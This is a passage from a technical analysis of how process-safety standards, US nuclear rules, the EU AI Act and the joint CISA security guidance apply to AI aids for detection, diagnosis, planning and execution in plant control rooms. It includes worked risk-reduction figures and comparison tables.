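The basic control system must be separate from the safety instrumented system, and independent enough that its failures don't compromise the safety functions, unless engineers build it to the same standard. If the safety instrumented system also runs an ordinary function, any hardware or software that could interfere with a safety function must meet that safety function's requirements. It would be very hard to show that a language model meets them. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. An AI program therefore belongs outside the safety instrumented system, whichever stage it automates. It can read the system's data but should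 not be able to write to the system.

When an alarm is part of an ordinary control system, a plant can claim that the operator's response reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. This means assuming that the operator and alarm together fail at least one time in ten. The plant can claim this reduction only if the operator can notice the alarm, knows what to do and has time to do it, and the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. EEMUA 191, the alarm guide, accepts a factor of up to 100 if engineers design the alarm as safety equipment and the response is simple and well practised, but it advises against claiming more for any human response.

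These limits matter for an AI program that filters alarms. Suppose that in simulator tests, operators respond correctly to the high-temperature alarm 92% of the time. The plant then installs a filter that wrongly hides this alarm in 3% of the cases where it is needed. The success rate falls to 0.92 × 0.97, or 89%, so the response fails 11% of the time. A risk reduction factor of 10 allows failure at most 10% of the time. The simplest solution is to exempt from the filter every alarm credited with reducing risk.

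An AI program that explains an alarm without changing it can still cause the operator's response to fail. If the program attributes the alarm to a faulty sensor while the vessel is overheating, the operator may wait too long. The risk-reduction credit for the alarm covers everything from the sensor to the operator's action, including the operator's diagnosis. A good explanation might raise the response's success rate from 92% to 97%, but the plant still couldn't claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10. It also couldn't count the alarm and the AI program's warning as two layers of protection if both use the same sensor and need the same operator.

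When AI sends commands, it can also create the hazard. IEC 61511 doesn't let engineers assume that an ordinary control system causes a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. It would be hard to justify a lower failure rate for an AI agent. In the example above, suppose the agent makes a harmful change to the vessel's temperature target once every two years. Hazardous events then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 a year, and the protection layers have to reduce the risk by a factor of 6,000 instead of 1,000. Tight limits on the agent's targets are therefore often cheaper than a better trip.

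### Nuclear guidance and the scale of AI autonomy

The NRC's staff review control-room automation against guidelines that O'Hara and colleagues helped to develop. A plant can propose another way to meet the regulations, so these guidelines aren't binding in themselves. They cover three matters that bear on AI:

- *Authority.* Operators should generally be able to redirect the automation, stop it and take over.
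- *Understanding.* Operators should know what the automation can and can't do, and be able to predict its actions. Its displays should show its goals, progress, reasoning and any difficulties.
- *Failure.* When conditions make the automation unreliable, it should degrade safely and inform operators early enough for them to become more involved.

All three requirements apply at every stage, but they are harder to meet at some stages than at others. An operator who switches off a detector still has the ordinary alarm list, but one who stops an automatic changeover halfway may have one pump off and the other not yet delivering water. Showing the reasoning is easy for a fixed limit but hard for a language model.

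The guidelines have separate sections for shared operation, operation by consent and operation by exception, so their details vary more with the level of automation than with the stage of the task. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged that many of the studies behind the guidelines used students doing simple tasks. They also found no method for deciding which combination of automation and operator involvement suits an application. A reviewer can therefore use the guidelines more easily to criticise a design than to show that its levels of automation are right.

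Federal licensing rules are stricter about execution. Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations has long reserved the controls that directly affect a reactor's power for licensed operators. Other equipment that may affect the power can be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI agent that moves control rods therefore raises a licensing question that a program for finding worn pumps does not, although the NRC can approve automatic control as part of the plant's design.

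The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published as NUREG-2261 for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, has a scale of AI autonomy that differs from the five levels of automation used so far.

| Autonomy level in NUREG-2261 | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1. Insight | AI helps people with decisions that don't affect plant safety or control |
| 2. Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person checks them and carries them out |
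| 3. Operation | AI makes decisions and acts under human supervision |
| 4. Fully autonomous | AI runs the system without relying on human intervention |

Higher autonomy levels "may require greater regulatory scrutiny", according to the draft plan quoted in Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022). The plan's autonomy scale doesn't treat diagnosis and planning separately, so an aid that identifies a failed pump and one that recommends a shutdown could both be at level 2. Operation by consent, in which a machine carries out a plan after the operator approves it, falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3 because the machine acts on a person's decision.

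The NRC's later work has mostly been preparation for rules. It published principles with the Canadian and British regulators in September 2024. According to GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector*, the principles cover how to manage AI based on its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. An assessment of gaps in the regulatory framework followed in October 2024, and the NRC discussed potential gaps at a workshop in September 2025.

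Nuclear Engineering International describes one gap in regulatory guidance. Some guides explain how to keep control room air breathable and radiation low during an accident, but if a plant could run with nobody in the room, the guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead. Guidance on periodic testing and monitoring is another gap, and it probably matters sooner because AI advice is much closer to use than an empty control room.

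The *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in September 2025, covers the agency's own use of AI. The NRC also lists a workshop on 15 September 2026 about its internal uses of AI and its progress on regulatory and technical questions. Neither the plan nor the workshop sets binding requirements for AI in a control room. For now, a plant has to justify an AI aid under rules that the NRC wrote for other equipment.

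### The EU AI Act: which plants and functions are high-risk

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include safety components in certain kinds of critical infrastructure: digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the categories in detail. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

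An AI system falls in this category only if it is a safety component and its user is an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity. The table shows how the draft applies to several kinds of plant.

| Plant | Can its AI be high-risk as critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|
| Oil refinery | No, the draft leaves out oil production, refining and treatment |
| Chemical works | No, chemical production is not on the list |
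| Hydrogen plant | No, the draft leaves out the hydrogen sector |
| Natural gas treatment plant | Yes, if the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Gas-fired power station | Yes, if the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Nuclear power station | Not for nuclear production, but possibly for the electrical parts |

So an AI agent at a refinery like the one at Milford Haven would fall outside this category, while a similar agent at a gas treatment plant could fall within it. They differ because the Act focuses on essential services, not because refineries are safer. Refineries and chemical works that hold large amounts of dangerous substances remain subject to the EU's separate law on major accidents.

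AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. The Act's original list of these laws includes those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both types of equipment that are common in chemical plants. A device that uses AI to limit the pressure in a boiler could therefore be high-risk, even in a refinery. An AI adviser that runs on a separate computer and only displays suggestions probably wouldn't be.

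The European Commission defines a safety component of critical infrastructure as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A component can qualify if, for example, it uses AI to monitor for situations that may directly lead to injury or damage, blocks a dangerous start, limits harm or triggers a safe stop. Software that only informs, supports or optimises does not qualify. The assessment should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

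This makes many diagnostic aids unlikely to qualify. If a gas-fired power station has an independent safety instrumented system, an aid that ranks the causes of a low-flow alarm is one source of information among several. But the boundary is unclear. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples on the European Commission's AI Act help site, classifies anomaly detection for electricity grids as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown procedures, but not when it flags anomalies for the operator to check. A control-room detector could easily fit both descriptions.

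### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A provider can exempt some Annex III systems under Article 6(3). The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to finished human work, and the detection of patterns in past human decisions. The European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, and most detection and diagnosis aids would have trouble meeting them:

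- A detector that flags a dangerous pressure does more than sort or reformat data. The condition on patterns doesn't help, because it concerns human decisions and not plant readings.
- An aid that ranks causes evaluates the case. The draft doesn't count scoring and ranking as narrow procedural tasks, and a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory.
- A tool that finds the relevant procedure without assessing the plant's state has a better chance, since indexing and searching are among the examples of preparatory work.
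- A program that points out a contradiction in the operator's finished plan might also qualify. It would not if it proposed a substantially different plan.

The exemption matters only for a system that would otherwise be high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects it to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than the exemption allows. It is therefore more important to establish whether a diagnostic aid is a safety component than whether it qualifies for the exemption.

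The European Commission states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, and a provider can't obtain the exemption simply by requiring human approval. Moving an agent from operation by exception to operation by consent may therefore make it safer, but it doesn't reduce the regulation that applies to it.

The draft treats linked components as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent into parts. In Vyas and Mercangöz's agent, for example, the program that looks up possible commands would be classified together with the rest of the agent, even if the provider considers it only preparatory. Dividing the agent into stages is still useful for designing and testing it.

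### Human oversight and the dates

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the system, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

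The Act applies these duties in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context, without separate rules for each stage, so engineers have to work out what the duties mean in a control room. The ability to disregard a diagnosis is of little use without an independent reading to compare it with. When the system executes commands, a stop button has to leave the plant in a safe condition, and some commands, such as opening a blowdown valve, can't be reversed. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for an overseer to judge a recommendation.

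The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III categories and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

McCann FitzGerald reads the new dates as exempting infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. However, the Commission's draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for this exemption. A plant should get the date confirmed before relying on the exemption. It should also ask whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant change, since suppliers may replace it several times a year.

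### Security guidance and language models

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, Britain and Germany, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), is voluntary and covers physical safety as well as security. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

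The agencies' reason is that language models can invent answers. The guidance does not define "safety decision" precisely enough to settle every case in a control room. A language model that shuts down a reactor by itself is clearly making a safety decision. If it instead tells the operator that a high-temperature alarm comes from a bad sensor, the operator formally decides what to do, but the model's diagnosis may have determined that decision.

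The demands are lightest for systems that only read data. For detection, CISA and its partners want plants to know the ratio of false alarms to real events, which is more useful than a false-positive rate alone. For diagnosis, they recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or what a person can see and hear at the machine.

They are more cautious about active control and recommend limiting it unless a human is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before the operator notices. If AI does act on the plant, the plant needs a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and thresholds for when to do so. Its existing safety and emergency procedures should also cover the AI's possible failures. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users, so that investigators can tell who issued a command.

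Buyers should ask suppliers for a way to disable AI features, and for a warning if the supplier discovers that its AI can give improper advice. This warning would be especially useful for a language model, because many plants may use the same model and receive the same bad recommendation.

### The requirements by stage, and two gaps

The table brings the main demands together. The EU column assumes that the plant is in one of the sectors that the Act covers.

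| Stage | IEC 61511 | US nuclear rules and guidance | EU AI Act | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A filter must not undermine an alarm that earns credit | Displays help operators tell a fault in the automation from one in the plant | High-risk if it directly protects the plant, but probably not if it only adds a warning | Compare false alarms with real events |
| Diagnosis | A misleading explanation can cost the operator's credit | Operators know when to rely on the aid and can see its reasoning | Often outside the category, but a ranking of causes is unlikely to qualify for the exemption | Check the output against other evidence |
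| Planning | The operator needs a clear response and enough time | A person checks recommendations at autonomy level 2 | Human approval does not remove a high-risk classification | Language models should not make safety decisions |
| Execution | AI stays out of the safety instrumented system, and its errors count as possible causes of a hazard | Operators can stop or redirect it, and licensing rules restrict reactor controls | Likely to be high-risk if it prevents or limits harm, with a safe way to stop it | Limit active control without a human, and keep a fallback |

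These rules handle advice badly when operators nearly always follow it. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of disturbances, and simulator tests show that crews reject only three in ten of its wrong recommendations. A wrong recommendation then reaches the plant in 3.5% of disturbances, even though a person approves every action. The EU draft recognises that a specific recommendation can be decisive, but it does so only when discussing the exemption. Its examples place some recommendation tools for electricity grids outside the high-risk category. A plant can use the measured 3.5% in its hazard analysis instead of assuming that the operator will catch the aid's mistakes.

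Approval is also of little value if the operator has no time to judge the plan. In the reflux-pump example, the slower language model's proposal would have reached the operator after the trip, even though the design nominally had a human in the loop. Process safety practice deals with this best, because it credits an operator's response only if there is time for it. Plants could apply the same test to every approval of an AI agent's plan, using times measured with busy crews.

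If an approval fails that test, an ordinary automatic changeover will usually be easier to justify than an autonomous AI agent. Engineers can thoroughly test the changeover's fixed logic, and the NRC's guidelines accept automatic action where people can't respond reliably in time. The AI can then work on slower faults, where the operator has time to check its advice.
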